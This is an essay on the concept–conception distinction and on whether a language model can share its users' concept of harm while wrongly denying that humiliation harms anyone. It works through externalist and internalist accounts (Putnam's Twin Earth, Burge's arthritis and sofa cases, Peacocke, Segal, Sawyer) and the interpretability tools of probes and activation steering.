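# Whether learned models can grasp a concept while holding mistaken beliefs about it

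## Concepts, conceptions and the question about models

Philosophers of mind distinguish a concept, which many thinkers can share, from a conception, which is roughly what one thinker believes about a thing and how they recognise it. This distinction helps explain how people with false beliefs about arthritis or sofas can still be thinking about them. It is less clear whether the distinction applies to trained AI models, particularly language models. Harm is a useful test case because developers want their models to avoid harmful output, and a model that misunderstands harm could behave in ways its developers did not intend.

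Suppose a language model answers that public humiliation never harms anyone, however users phrase the question. Users describe a teacher who mocks a stammering pupil in front of the class, or a manager who reads an employee's mistakes aloud at a staff party. The model summarises each scene correctly but answers that no one was harmed. People could reasonably disagree about what has gone wrong.

### Three diagnoses

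One answer is that the model has the same concept of harm as its users but a false belief about humiliation. This false-belief diagnosis covers two different mistakes. The model may be wrong about humiliation, for instance if it believes that the shame passes in a minute and has no lasting effect. Or it may know what humiliation does to people but be wrong about harm, because it believes that only damage to the body counts.

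Whether models have beliefs at all is still debated, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges. The benchmark uses a modest standard for belief, consistent answers across related questions, and it found that larger models pass such consistency checks more often. By that standard, the imagined model believes that humiliation is harmless.

On a different-concept diagnosis, the model uses the word "harm" for something narrower, such as bodily injury. What it asserts about humiliation is then true, or nearly true, and it only appears to disagree with its users. Critics of the philosopher Tyler Burge have made this argument about people. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* sets out their objection that a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis" has some other concept, the one that best fits his understanding. The paper replies that no other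 concept fits, because the patient takes his own understanding to be partial.

Finally, the model may have no concept of harm and may only produce words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a strong version of this diagnosis. They argue that a speaker's intentions help determine what any expression means on a given occasion, as when someone reports a bat stuck in the window and means the animal rather than the sports equipment. On their account, language models lack the right kind of intentions. If they are right, the sentence about humiliation is meaningless, and so neither true nor false.

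Many philosophers and cognitive scientists resist that conclusion. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), hold that models probably capture important aspects of meaning through conceptual role, the way each concept connects with others. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), raise the possibility that a model's concepts could match human ones through deference, where other speakers' usage determines what one's own word applies to.

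The hardest diagnoses to tell apart are those that credit the model with some concept. Suppose one model shares the ordinary concept of harm but believes that only bodily damage is harm, while another uses the word "harm" to mean bodily injury. They will give the same answers to many questions, and we need a theory of concepts to determine whether they differ and, if so, how.

### Concept, extension and conception

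A concept, in the sense that suits this question, is a constituent of thoughts that different thinkers can share. The thought that insults cause harm and the thought that harm calls for compensation both contain the concept of harm. The extension of a concept or word is the set of things to which it correctly applies. The extension of "harm" includes broken legs and, if most people are right, many humiliations.

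That definition needs the word "correctly" because thinkers misapply their concepts. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2014) offers a comparison in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*. A frog will snap at a pellet as readily as at a fly. One could count whatever the frog swallows as its prey, but Millikan points out that one would then need a new word for the things the reflex was designed to catch. Likewise, someone's habits of applying a concept do not by themselves determine its extension.

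Millikan defines a thinker's conception as "the sum of the various ways that you have of recognizing a thing" (quoted in Lalumera 2013, *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*). Your conception includes everything you know about the thing, since any of it might one day help you identify it. None of these ways of recognizing a thing is infallible. Millikan observes in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) that there are conditions in which you would mistake even members of your own family for someone else.

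Conceptions can also change completely while the concept stays the same. Millikan once recognised her mother by smell and later did not, but she was thinking of the same person throughout. Two competent speakers may even have conceptions that do not overlap at all. One of her examples is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned English through touch, and wrote about clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Millikan (2025) concludes in *Unicepts* that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. "Unicept" is her later term for a person's store of information about some subject. Shea explains in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* that the term marks her view that what a unicept refers to does not depend on which things fit the stored information.

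Millikan's theory may be of limited help with the concept of harm. She offers it only for what she calls substances, things that a thinker can meet again and keep learning about because their properties recur for a reason. The category is broad, and includes people, water, biological species, war and dinnertime, but harm is not an obvious member.

Burge's version of the distinction, which Abath (2020) sets out in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, is not restricted to substances. For Burge, a correct definition gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for something to fall under a concept. Thinkers often do not know that definition, but they have conceptions, which are roughly the explanations they could give if asked what the word means or covers. These can be incomplete or wrong. Burge therefore wrote in 1993 that "one may think with a concept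 even though one has incompletely mastered it", where incomplete mastery means attaching a mistaken conception to the concept. On this view, the model can think about harm, the same thing its users are thinking about, even though its account of harm mentions only wounds and fractures.

Burge and Millikan use "conception" somewhat differently. Burge's conceptions are explications, which a thinker can put into words, while Millikan's include recognitional habits that a person may be unable to describe. A model's explications and habits could differ widely, since it might recite a sound definition of harm and still sort cases badly, or the reverse. It is safest to let the term cover all the beliefs, examples and recognitional habits that a thinker or a community attaches to a concept.

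To possess a concept is to be able to have thoughts that contain it, and philosophers disagree about how much understanding that takes. Kent Bach objected in 1987 that he could not see what understanding a concept might be beyond possessing it. Christopher Peacocke reserves possession for full mastery and sets a lower bar for attributing beliefs to someone in terms of the concept. For that, it is enough that the person sincerely asserts sentences with the word, knows roughly what kind of thing the word stands for, and defers to other speakers. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Burge and Peacocke can both say that the arthritis patient has beliefs about arthritis. Abath would drop the phrase "incomplete understanding" and say that the patient knows in part what arthritis is. The humiliation model might then know in part what harm is, which raises the question of how small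 that part can be.

### Two uses of the word "concept"

Psychologists and philosophers often talk past each other about concepts because they are trying to explain different things. Psychologists typically want to know how people categorize things and draw inferences about them. They explain this by information in people's heads, such as a list of typical features, a few remembered examples, or a rough theory of what causes what. People are slower to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a typical bird, and a psychologist's account of the concept of a bird should explain the delay. Philosophers more often want to know what makes a thought a thought about birds, and in what circumstances it would be true.

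Lalumera collects other ways of drawing the contrast. Philosophers tend to treat concepts as abstract objects, while psychologists tend to treat them as particular items in a mind. Philosophers also tie concepts more closely to deliberation and language. Some writers conclude that the word "concept" is ambiguous, but Lalumera prefers to see two related meanings. Millikan's way of relating them is the most helpful here. She holds that psychologists have mostly studied conceptions, and that they ought to. So when a psychologist reports that two groups have different concepts of harm, the groups may still share a single concept in the philosopher's sense and have different conceptions of it.

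AI researchers use the word "concept" in their own way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, for example, work on a tool that lists which concepts are active in a model partway through its processing. This use is closer to the psychologist's, because it concerns what happens inside the system. A researcher who finds a "harm concept" in a model in this sense has found something worth explaining, but it may or may not be the concept of harm that the model's users have.

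### Inside a language model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one. The strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the model processes an immense amount of text and predicts the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, often based on human ratings. Any conception of harm the model has comes from human uses of the word and from the examples and rewards in post-training, since nobody writes a definition of harm into the weights.

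As text passes through the network, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that these lists carry rich information about what the model is computing but are opaque to human readers. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the model uses. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

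One can treat a list of activations as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a large body of evidence indicates that models represent many features as directions in that space. A direction for harm, if a model has one, would be a vector along which descriptions of harmful events differ from descriptions of harmless ones. A simple way to look for it is to average the activations for each group and subtract:

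*v* = (average for harmful descriptions) − (average for harmless descriptions)

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs "harmful" if the sum passes a threshold. A researcher could run such a probe while the imagined model processes the scene with the stammering pupil. If the probe output "harmful" but the model then denied any harm, the researcher would have reason to examine the denial more closely.

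A probe can pick up information that plays no part in what the model does. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, uses this problem to motivate a second method, steering. Steering means adding a direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + *av* for some chosen strength *a*, and watching how the output changes. If adding the harm direction makes the model call a harmless event harmful, the direction has some influence on its answers. Steering works well in some cases and poorly in others, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) stresses.

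*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a match between a model's internal states and some state of the world does not establish that the model represents that state. Two models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input. For example, a direction that separates harmful from harmless descriptions might be tracking violent vocabulary rather than harm. Researchers also lack a complete account of a model's mechanisms against which to check their interpretation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has turned from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms towards work with more immediate uses in safety.

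### Evidence, a distinction, or neither

What to do about the humiliation model depends on what is wrong with it. If it has a false belief, it needs evidence. If the belief is about humiliation, the evidence might be testimony from people who left a school or a job after being humiliated. If the belief is about harm itself, facts about humiliation will not be enough, and it is better to argue from other cases, such as fraud and slander, which nearly everyone counts as harmful even though they do not injure the body.

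None of this helps if the model uses "harm" to mean bodily injury. It could then accept every report of lasting distress and still give the same answers without making a mistake. It needs to use "bodily injury" for the narrow notion and "harm" for the broader one that its users have in mind. Once it does, the disagreement may disappear immediately. Lalumera argues that Burge's eccentric theorist of sofas, by contrast, shares our concept, because agreeing to use "sofa" in two senses would not end that dispute. The theorist wants to persuade everyone else that they are wrong about the same objects.

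Developers who keep presenting evidence to a model with a narrower concept may decide that it is callous or impervious to reasons, when it has only been answering a different question. If the model has a false belief instead, giving it a second word will not correct the belief.

If the model has no concept of harm, it has no belief to correct with evidence and no meaning to clarify by drawing a distinction. Developers can still train it to stop producing the sentence, and they would have reason to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider such outputs meaningless but accept that readers can acquire true beliefs from them, and presumably readers can acquire false ones the same way. But training the model this way might change its answer under any of the diagnoses, so success would not show which diagnosis is right.

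## The view that the world and the community fix the concept

Externalism is the theory of concepts most favourable to the false-belief diagnosis. Externalists hold that a person's concepts depend partly on their physical or social surroundings, so someone can be badly wrong about a thing and still share everyone else's concept of it. Internalists think that a person's concepts depend only on what goes on inside that person.

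Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 6*, quotes an illustration from the philosopher Sarah Sawyer. Suppose one person believes that all cats have fur and another knows that some are hairless. A hairless cat runs past, and they disagree about whether it was a cat. It seems natural to say that one of them has something to learn about cats, and externalists try to explain how that can be so. If each of them instead meant by "cat" whatever fits their own beliefs, both would be right and there would be no real disagreement, which is hard to accept.

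### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism was originally about words. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that no notion of meaning can satisfy two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that meaning determines extension, so two words with the same meaning must apply to the same things.

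Putnam asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water", and at normal temperatures and pressures no one could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, but they would change their minds after analysing the liquid.

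Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings, interior monologue and beliefs about "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word still applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have made a mistake that no one could detect for another fifty years or so.

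To explain how a word can apply so precisely when its users know so little, Putnam looks at how people teach it. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", on the assumption that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what other speakers call "water". If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker takes the lesson back. The rule behind the lesson is roughly this:

*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff that we, around here, call "water"

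Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and speakers can follow the rule for centuries without being able to answer it.

Oscar therefore needs very little knowledge, but there has to be water around for him or his neighbours to point to, and he has to treat his ways of recognising it as fallible. If he insisted that any clear, drinkable liquid counted as water, whatever its hidden nature, XYZ would be water in his sense of the word.

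Edmonds reports that Putnam first drew this conclusion only about meaning and later extended it to thought, so that Oscar thinks about water while his double thinks about something else. Burge had argued for the same extension. He thinks that the two Oscars have different concepts, which is a stronger claim than that their beliefs are about different things. *Other Bodies* (1982) opens with an example of the weaker claim, which Burge considers fairly uncontroversial. Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been about the other apple, and false, though Alfred himself would have been no different. But he would still have been applying the same concept, that of being wholesome.

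Putnam's account left some room to deny this, because he compared "water" to words such as "I" and "here". Two people who each think "I have a headache" are thinking about different people, but arguably with the same concept of themselves. The comparison fails when someone travels to Twin Earth, because their word "here" then refers to a new place while their word "water" still denotes H2O, as a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. Philosophers still disagree somewhat about how to get from Putnam's story to a conclusion about thought. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, argues that Burge's way fails but another succeeds.

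Burge also allows several ways to meet the requirement of contact with water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a thinker might have encountered water, picked up the concept from other people, or theorised about it.

### Elms, beeches and deference

Putnam's other famous example comes from ordinary life. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his idea of an elm was exactly the same as his idea of a beech. (He called these ideas "concepts", but Burge and Millikan would call them conceptions.) Even so, he was talking about elms when he said "elm", and he would have been wrong if he had called a beech an elm.

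Putnam could talk about elms because other people can recognise them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour, and compares some words to a hammer, which one person can use, and others to a steamship, which takes several people to operate. Plenty of people wear gold rings and care that the gold is real, but only a few know how to test it, and everyone else relies on them.

Relying on other speakers' use or corrections in this way is called deference, and it is usually implicit. Putnam could mention an elm without consulting a botanist or even thinking of one. He only had to use the word as a member of a community in which somebody could tell elms from other trees.

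Deference cannot fully explain Twin Earth, because in 1750 Oscar had no experts on the composition of water to rely on. Putnam concludes that society and the physical world both help determine what words refer to.

A speaker cannot rely on other people for everything. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects of some kind, and who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. Putnam thinks that the word still has its ordinary extension when this person uses it, but that we would not say he had acquired it. To acquire a word, a speaker has to know its stereotype, a conventional idea of what such things are like. English speakers have to know that tigers are typically striped, while for elms it is enough to know that they are common deciduous trees.

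The stereotype can be inaccurate. Gold is stereotypically yellow, but Putnam says that pure gold is nearly white and that the gold in jewellery looks yellow because of the copper in it. The minimum a speaker must know also varies between communities. Putnam imagines a tribe in which anyone who cannot tell an elm from a beech does not count as knowing either word. So in the elm case, a thinker must have a little conventional information, some of which may be false, and neighbours who know more.

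### The arthritis argument

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man whose false belief contradicts the dictionary, whereas Putnam only lacked knowledge about elms. The man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

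Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his sensations and all the words he has heard and spoken are the same, right up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in this community also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the kind he has in his thigh. So when he says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he is using the word correctly.

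Burge concludes that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" in his community does not mean arthritis, he knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. The two men therefore have different thoughts although everything inside them is the same, so the difference must come from their communities.

On Burge's argument, the first man already has the concept of arthritis before he accepts the doctor's correction. Burge remarks that the argument would still work if the man had dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear. The man's counterpart is just as willing to accept correction, so which concept someone has must depend on the usage he defers to as well as on his readiness to defer. The man's reaction to the doctor is better seen as evidence that he meant all along to use the word as others do.

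Internalists can reply that the patient had a private concept, call it "tharthritis", which covers inflamed joints and similar ailments in the thigh. In that case his belief was true, and he and the doctor meant different things by "arthritis".

The patient's reaction makes this hard to believe. If he had been right about his tharthritis, the dictionary would have given him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He might have agreed to use a different word, as people do when they discover they have been speaking a different dialect. Instead he decides he was mistaken and wants another diagnosis.

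The reply would also be hard to confine to this one patient. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that for any word, many people will typically apply it slightly differently in unusual cases. Some people, for example, might call an overstuffed armchair a sofa. If each of these differences gave the speaker a private concept, we would have to reinterpret most ordinary reports of what people believe. We could no longer say that the patient and his doctor both believe that arthritis is painful. We would also need a separate psychological generalisation for each private concept, instead of saying that people who think they have arthritis tend to see a doctor.

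None of this proves that Burge is right. He describes the third step as "an interpretation" of the imagined case, and Sawyer stresses that the argument is not deductive. Internalist interpretations are consistent with the story, but they require all that reinterpretation. Some internalists accept this, while Åsa Wikforss has argued that they need not, because the patient's mistake may not be conceptual. We may also describe each other's beliefs so tolerantly because it is convenient, and our descriptions may be a poor guide to the concepts people really have.

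Still, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers now reject Burge's general conclusion. The argument rests on the modest premise that people can think about arthritis or electrons without being infallible about what they are. Burge's patient is rational, speaks English competently, is right about most aspects of arthritis, and is willing to let others correct him. The argument does not show how much of this he could lose and still have the concept.

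### The sofa argument

Burge's *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986) describes a thinker who knows the definition of a term and does not defer to others about it. The arthritis case, by contrast, might show only that a thinker can be ignorant of a definition if he defers to people who know it.

This man, whom Burge calls A, is a fully competent speaker who uses the word "sofa" reliably and knows what everyone says about sofas. He begins to doubt what they say and to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts. He admits that people have sat on some of them, but thinks that most would collapse under any considerable weight. He believes that the usual remarks about what sofas are for "conceal, or represent a delusion about, an entirely different practice" (Burge, quoted in Segal 2006, *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*). He is willing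 to test his theory and proposes reasonable tests.

A also has a double, B, who lives among objects that look just like sofas but are works of art or religious artefacts. Most of them would break if anyone sat on them. Burge calls these objects "safos". B assumes that everyone around him takes safos to be furniture, and he gradually comes to doubt that they are. His doubt is correct, but his neighbours already knew that safos aren't furniture. A is wrong to doubt that sofas are furniture, though he is right that his neighbours think they are. Burge concludes that A and B have different concepts although they are physically indistinguishable.

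The sofa argument applies to more concepts than the arthritis argument because A understands the language. He could recite the definition of "sofa" as well as anyone, but he rejects it because he has a strange theory about sofas. People can have strange theories about almost anything, so Burge thought the argument could be adapted to "any substantive notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs, properties" (quoted in Sawyer).

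Rattan (2010) explains in *Intellect and Concept* why doubting a definition in this way can seem impossible. To doubt a truth that belongs to a concept, you need to grasp the concept, but the doubt seems to show that you don't. Burge answers that competent speakers arrive at a definition of "sofa" by considering typical examples, trying to say what they have in common, and eventually agreeing on a description. The examples come first, and they can show that the description was wrong. A is wondering whether people have described these objects correctly, and he can do that only if he is thinking about the same objects.

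If that is right, the community is not the final authority on its own concepts. Burge draws this conclusion, and Sawyer accepts that the difference between A and B is ultimately due to the objects around them. A's case depends on his world containing sofas, on his ability to pick them out, and on his willingness to revise his belief in light of the evidence. In Burge's story, the tests show that A is wrong, and he accepts the result. Deference to other people's opinions about sofas matters much less than it did for the arthritis patient, since A has heard those opinions and thinks they are false.

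Sawyer uses the two cases to separate two kinds of error. Someone who calls armchairs sofas has an incomplete grasp of the concept, because they cannot reliably tell sofas from other things. A can tell them apart, so he has a full grasp of the concept but a false theory. By this standard, the humiliation model has an incomplete grasp of harm if it counts only bodily damage, and a false theory if its only mistake is about how humiliation affects people. Even an incomplete grasp is a grasp, so in either case the model could share its users' concept of harm.

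### Meaning, concept and conception

If competent speakers can misdescribe sofas, a whole community could be wrong about what one of its concepts applies to. In *Concept pluralism in conceptual engineering*, Sawyer (2021) develops a theory that allows for this. Philosophers often use "meaning" and "concept" interchangeably, but Sawyer thinks a word has a meaning and also expresses a concept, and that the two can differ.

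The meaning of a word depends on how people in the community use it and whom they defer to, and it reflects what the community currently takes the thing to be. The concept ultimately depends on a causal connection between thinkers and the property itself, whatever they believe about it. An individual's conception helps explain what that person says and does. When a child sees a whale and shouts "Look at that gigantic fish", we can understand the remark by considering what the child believes about fish.

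Sawyer illustrates the difference between meaning and concept with the sentence "Whales are not fish". If someone had said this in 1700, other speakers could legitimately have corrected them, because it went against the way people used the word "fish". But the sentence expressed a true thought, so the speaker met the standard set by the truth and not the one set by linguistic practice. Someone who deferred to the majority would have used the word properly but ended up with a false belief.

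For this reason Sawyer prefers not to describe deference as deference to experts. The people others regard as experts may know more than their neighbours and still be wrong. They are also open to correction, so deference can run in more than one direction, and who gets deferred to can depend on power as well as competence. Sawyer holds that deference helps to fix the meaning of every word, including "hipster" and "banter", and points out that children learn every word by being corrected, usually by people with no special expertise. Putnam, by contrast, thought that "chair" involved no division of linguistic labour.

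The whale example is persuasive only if people in 1700 were already thinking about the category that we now call fish. They may instead have meant any animal that lives and swims in the sea, in which case whales were fish in their sense and nobody was mistaken. Biology does not obviously settle the matter, since fish do not form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Lungfish, for example, are more closely related to us than to trout. Sawyer's more cautious general claim is that if two communities really do have different views of the same subject matter, that is a reason to think they share a concept.

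Sometimes two communities that use a word differently have no shared subject matter to be wrong about. Sawyer imagines one community that uses "juice" only for fruit juice and another that uses it for any soft drink, including lemonade. Neither is mistaken, because what counts as juice depends only on what people call juice, so the two communities have different concepts. Sawyer says the same about the concept of a game. Gold and tigers are different, because everyone could be wrong about what they are.

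Sawyer thinks communities can also be wrong about justice and moral goodness, even though no one can construct a Twin Earth story about them like Putnam's about water. She expects disagreement about which concepts belong in which group, since people who doubt there are objective moral facts will want to classify justice differently. The same dispute could arise over harm.

Finally, Sawyer distinguishes what determines a concept from how a person acquires it. The concept of a whale depends on the community's contact with whales, but an individual can acquire it from a description without encountering one. The description may be too vague to distinguish whales from other animals, or even false. A child in 1700 who had never seen the sea could have acquired the concept by being told that whales are the largest fish in it.

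## The view that a large enough error changes the concept

A child can acquire the concept of a whale from a false description, but some errors seem too large for the person making them to have the concept. Burge mentions a person who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a kind of fruit drink. As Wikforss notes in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, Burge accepts that if this person asks for more orangutan at breakfast, we should not report that they want an ape.

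Externalists and their critics both accept that someone can be too wrong to have a concept, but they disagree about where the limit lies. Some critics think a few particular beliefs or inferences are essential to each concept, so someone who gets even one of them wrong lacks the concept. Others think it depends on how much the person gets wrong overall.

### Inferences a thinker cannot do without

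Suppose someone agrees that it is raining and windy, but says she has no idea whether it is raining. She isn't joking, and she does the same with every sentence that contains "and". She seems to lack the concept of conjunction, which other people express with that word.

Peacocke built a theory on examples like this in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*. To have the concept of conjunction, he thinks, you must find three kinds of inference compelling:

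from *A* and *B* separately, to "*A* and *B*"

from "*A* and *B*", to *A*

from "*A* and *B*", to *B*

Peacocke calls this a possession condition, and he holds that every concept has one that makes it the concept it is. To meet it, as Greenberg explains in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (2007), a person must find these steps compelling because of their form, and without deriving them from another principle. Someone who accepts that it is raining only because she can see the rain does not meet the condition. But a tired person who misses the inference may still have the concept.

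A possession condition for harm is harder to write. Greenberg suggests that mastering the concept of cruelty may require treating an act's cruelty as a reason against it. A condition for harm could require something similar, and the humiliation model would meet it if it warned people against whatever it counted as harm. Alternatively, the condition could require inferring "this harmed him" from "this left him worse off". The model would fail that condition if it counted the stammering pupil as worse off but not as harmed.

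Peacocke later tried to explain how people can use a concept well and describe it badly. One example is Isaac Newton's concept of a limit. For the curve *y* = *x*², Newton could work out that the ratio

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²) / *h* = 2*x* + *h*

approaches 2*x* as *h* shrinks towards zero. He was often right about particular limits, but his attempts to say what a limit is were confused, and mathematicians took more than a century to find a precise definition. (Roughly, 2*x* is the limit because the ratio stays as close to 2*x* as you like once *h* is close enough to zero.)

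It would be odd to say that Newton was not thinking about limits. In 1998 Peacocke proposed that thinkers like Newton have an implicit conception, a tacit grasp of what the concept requires, which guides their judgements about particular cases even if they cannot put it into words. *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998), a reply to Peacocke, describes these conceptions as implicit in what the thinker does and argues that they are patterns of practical inference.

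A model could resemble Newton if it sorted cases of harm as well as its users do but defined harm as damage to the body. Burge's arthritis patient is different because he applies the word "arthritis" to the wrong part of his body. According to Peacocke, the patient has beliefs about arthritis only because he defers to other speakers.

### A private concept for Burge's patient

In *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000), Segal defended the internalist view that the patient has a private concept that is true of the ailment in his thigh.

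This reading makes it easy to explain how the patient reasons. He and his counterpart in Burge's other community both fear that their disease is spreading, and both go to the doctor about it. Their concepts play the same role in their thinking, so a psychologist might reasonably say that they have the same concept.

Segal begins with an argument that the philosopher Brian Loar devised in the 1980s. Suppose the patient, Alf, goes to France and learns to use the word "arthrite" competently, without realising that it translates "arthritis". He now says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh, and denies in French that he has *arthrite* there. Alf is rational, since he thinks these are two different conditions. He therefore seems to have two concepts, although the words have the same public meaning.

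Segal considers this part of the argument almost irrefutable but is less confident about what follows. If Alf's French word expresses the concept of arthritis, his English word must express some other concept. There is then no good reason to think that this other concept applies only to inflamed joints, or that Alf's counterpart lacks it.

One objection to private concepts was that they would force us to reinterpret most ordinary reports of what people believe. Segal answers that such reports only have to be close enough for the purposes of the conversation. We can say that Alf and his doctor both believe arthritis is painful, even if their concepts differ slightly. Psychologists can also ignore small differences when they generalise about people, just as astronomers sometimes treat the planets as spheres.

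Loar was more willing to compromise with Burge. He held that a belief has a social content, which our reports capture, and a psychological content, which is how the believer conceives of things. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, objects that these contents can contradict each other. He imagines Paul, who thinks that some of the animals called "cats" are giant salamanders that mimic cats. Paul mutters that one of them is stalking crickets next door, and his aunt reports that he thinks there is a cat in the neighbours' yard. On Loar's view, the social content of Paul's belief would be about a feline mammal, while its psychological content would be about a feline amphibian. Pitt prefers to say that the aunt's report is natural but not literally true.

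In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) argues that the report that Burge's patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh can be true even if he lacks the concept of arthritis. The sentence "Oedipus wanted to marry his mother" is true if it means that the woman he wanted to marry was his mother, and false if it means that he thought of her that way. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* and the second *de dicto*. McKinsey thinks that the patient's belief is *de re*, and that he is referring to whatever doctors mean by "arthritis". If he were using the concept itself, he would believe that he had an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which is absurd.

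McKinsey also describes a case in which a researcher called Arthur has discovered arthritis but not yet named it. Arthur describes it to his friend Oscar, a hypochondriac, who bets that he has it in his thigh. We could say that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although no word in his language means arthritis. McKinsey concludes that such reports do not depend on the believer's linguistic community. Externalists could answer that Oscar is deferring to Arthur, and that a community of two is enough.

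Segal finds the *de re* reading natural for Burge's sofa theorist, who thinks that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, but not for the arthritis patient. To find out what the theorist means, Segal would ask him about a long upholstered seat made purely for sitting on. If the theorist says it would not be a sofa, his concept excludes ordinary sofas. If he says it would be an unusual sofa, his concept is too broad, because it also covers delicate objects of worship that would break if anyone sat on them.

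If people's verdicts on imaginary cases determine what their concepts apply to, either answer would show that the theorist has a different concept. Burge need not accept that they do. The theorist may be wrong about the imaginary cases too, because he has a false theory of what makes something a sofa.

### What the patient thinks of his own understanding

Externalists can also object that the arthritis patient's concept is not a private one, because he thinks his doctor understands arthritis better than he does. If his concept were whatever matched his present beliefs, the doctor could not correct him about it.

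An internalist could include the patient's deference to doctors in his private concept, so that it applied to whatever doctors call "arthritis". But then the concept would apply only to inflamed joints, and his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh would be false after all.

This reply works less well for people who think they understand a concept completely. Greenberg describes someone who masters a sophisticated concept at school and gradually forgets part of it without noticing. She has no reason to defer to anyone, but she may still have thoughts that involve the concept. A model that treated its account of harm as complete would raise the same problem.

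### Two concepts for one word

Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, sets out a version of Loar's argument that doesn't need a second language, and then argues against it. Alf is a teenager who knows that his Uncle Bob had arthritis but has never wondered whether it has anything to do with joints. Later he learns all about arthritis in medical school, but he mistakenly decides that the word has two meanings, like "bank", and that Uncle Bob had the other condition. So he says both "Uncle Bob had arthritis" and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis".

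Alf is confused but not irrational, so he seems to be using two concepts. The one he learned at medical school is surely the concept of arthritis, since he knows the definition and much else about the disease. The one he has had since childhood must be a different concept. So he had no beliefs about arthritis as a teenager, at least *de dicto*. The same would be true of almost anyone who doesn't know the definition, because they could all fall into Alf's confusion.

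Frances replies that the same reasoning would show that almost nobody had the concept of gold until recently. Suppose you know little chemistry, and a physicist repeats Putnam's remark that pure gold is nearly white. You conclude that he must be talking about some other substance called "gold", since the gold you know is yellow. By the argument's reasoning, you never had the concept of gold, and neither did anyone else whom a physicist could have confused in the same way. The argument is much more likely to contain a mistake.

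Frances thinks the argument mistakenly uses "concept" in more than one sense. Alf does have two conceptions of arthritis, one from childhood and one from medical school, but people can have beliefs about arthritis without all having the same conception of it. If "concept" instead means whatever helps to make his beliefs true or false, the argument depends on Alf being able to tell by reflection whether he was using the same concept twice, which Frances doubts. That doubt also weakens Loar's original argument, since Alf may be using one concept in English and French without knowing it.

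Many language models work in several languages, so one of them might answer "no" in English and "yes" in French when asked whether humiliation is harmful. This would show that it had connected the English and French words for harm with different information, but it could still have a single concept of harm.

### Whether the patient's mistake is conceptual

Wikforss defends a form of internalism that doesn't rely on private concepts. She agrees with Burge that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis and a false belief about his thigh. But she thinks he has the concept because he mostly uses the word correctly, not because he belongs to a community that includes experts.

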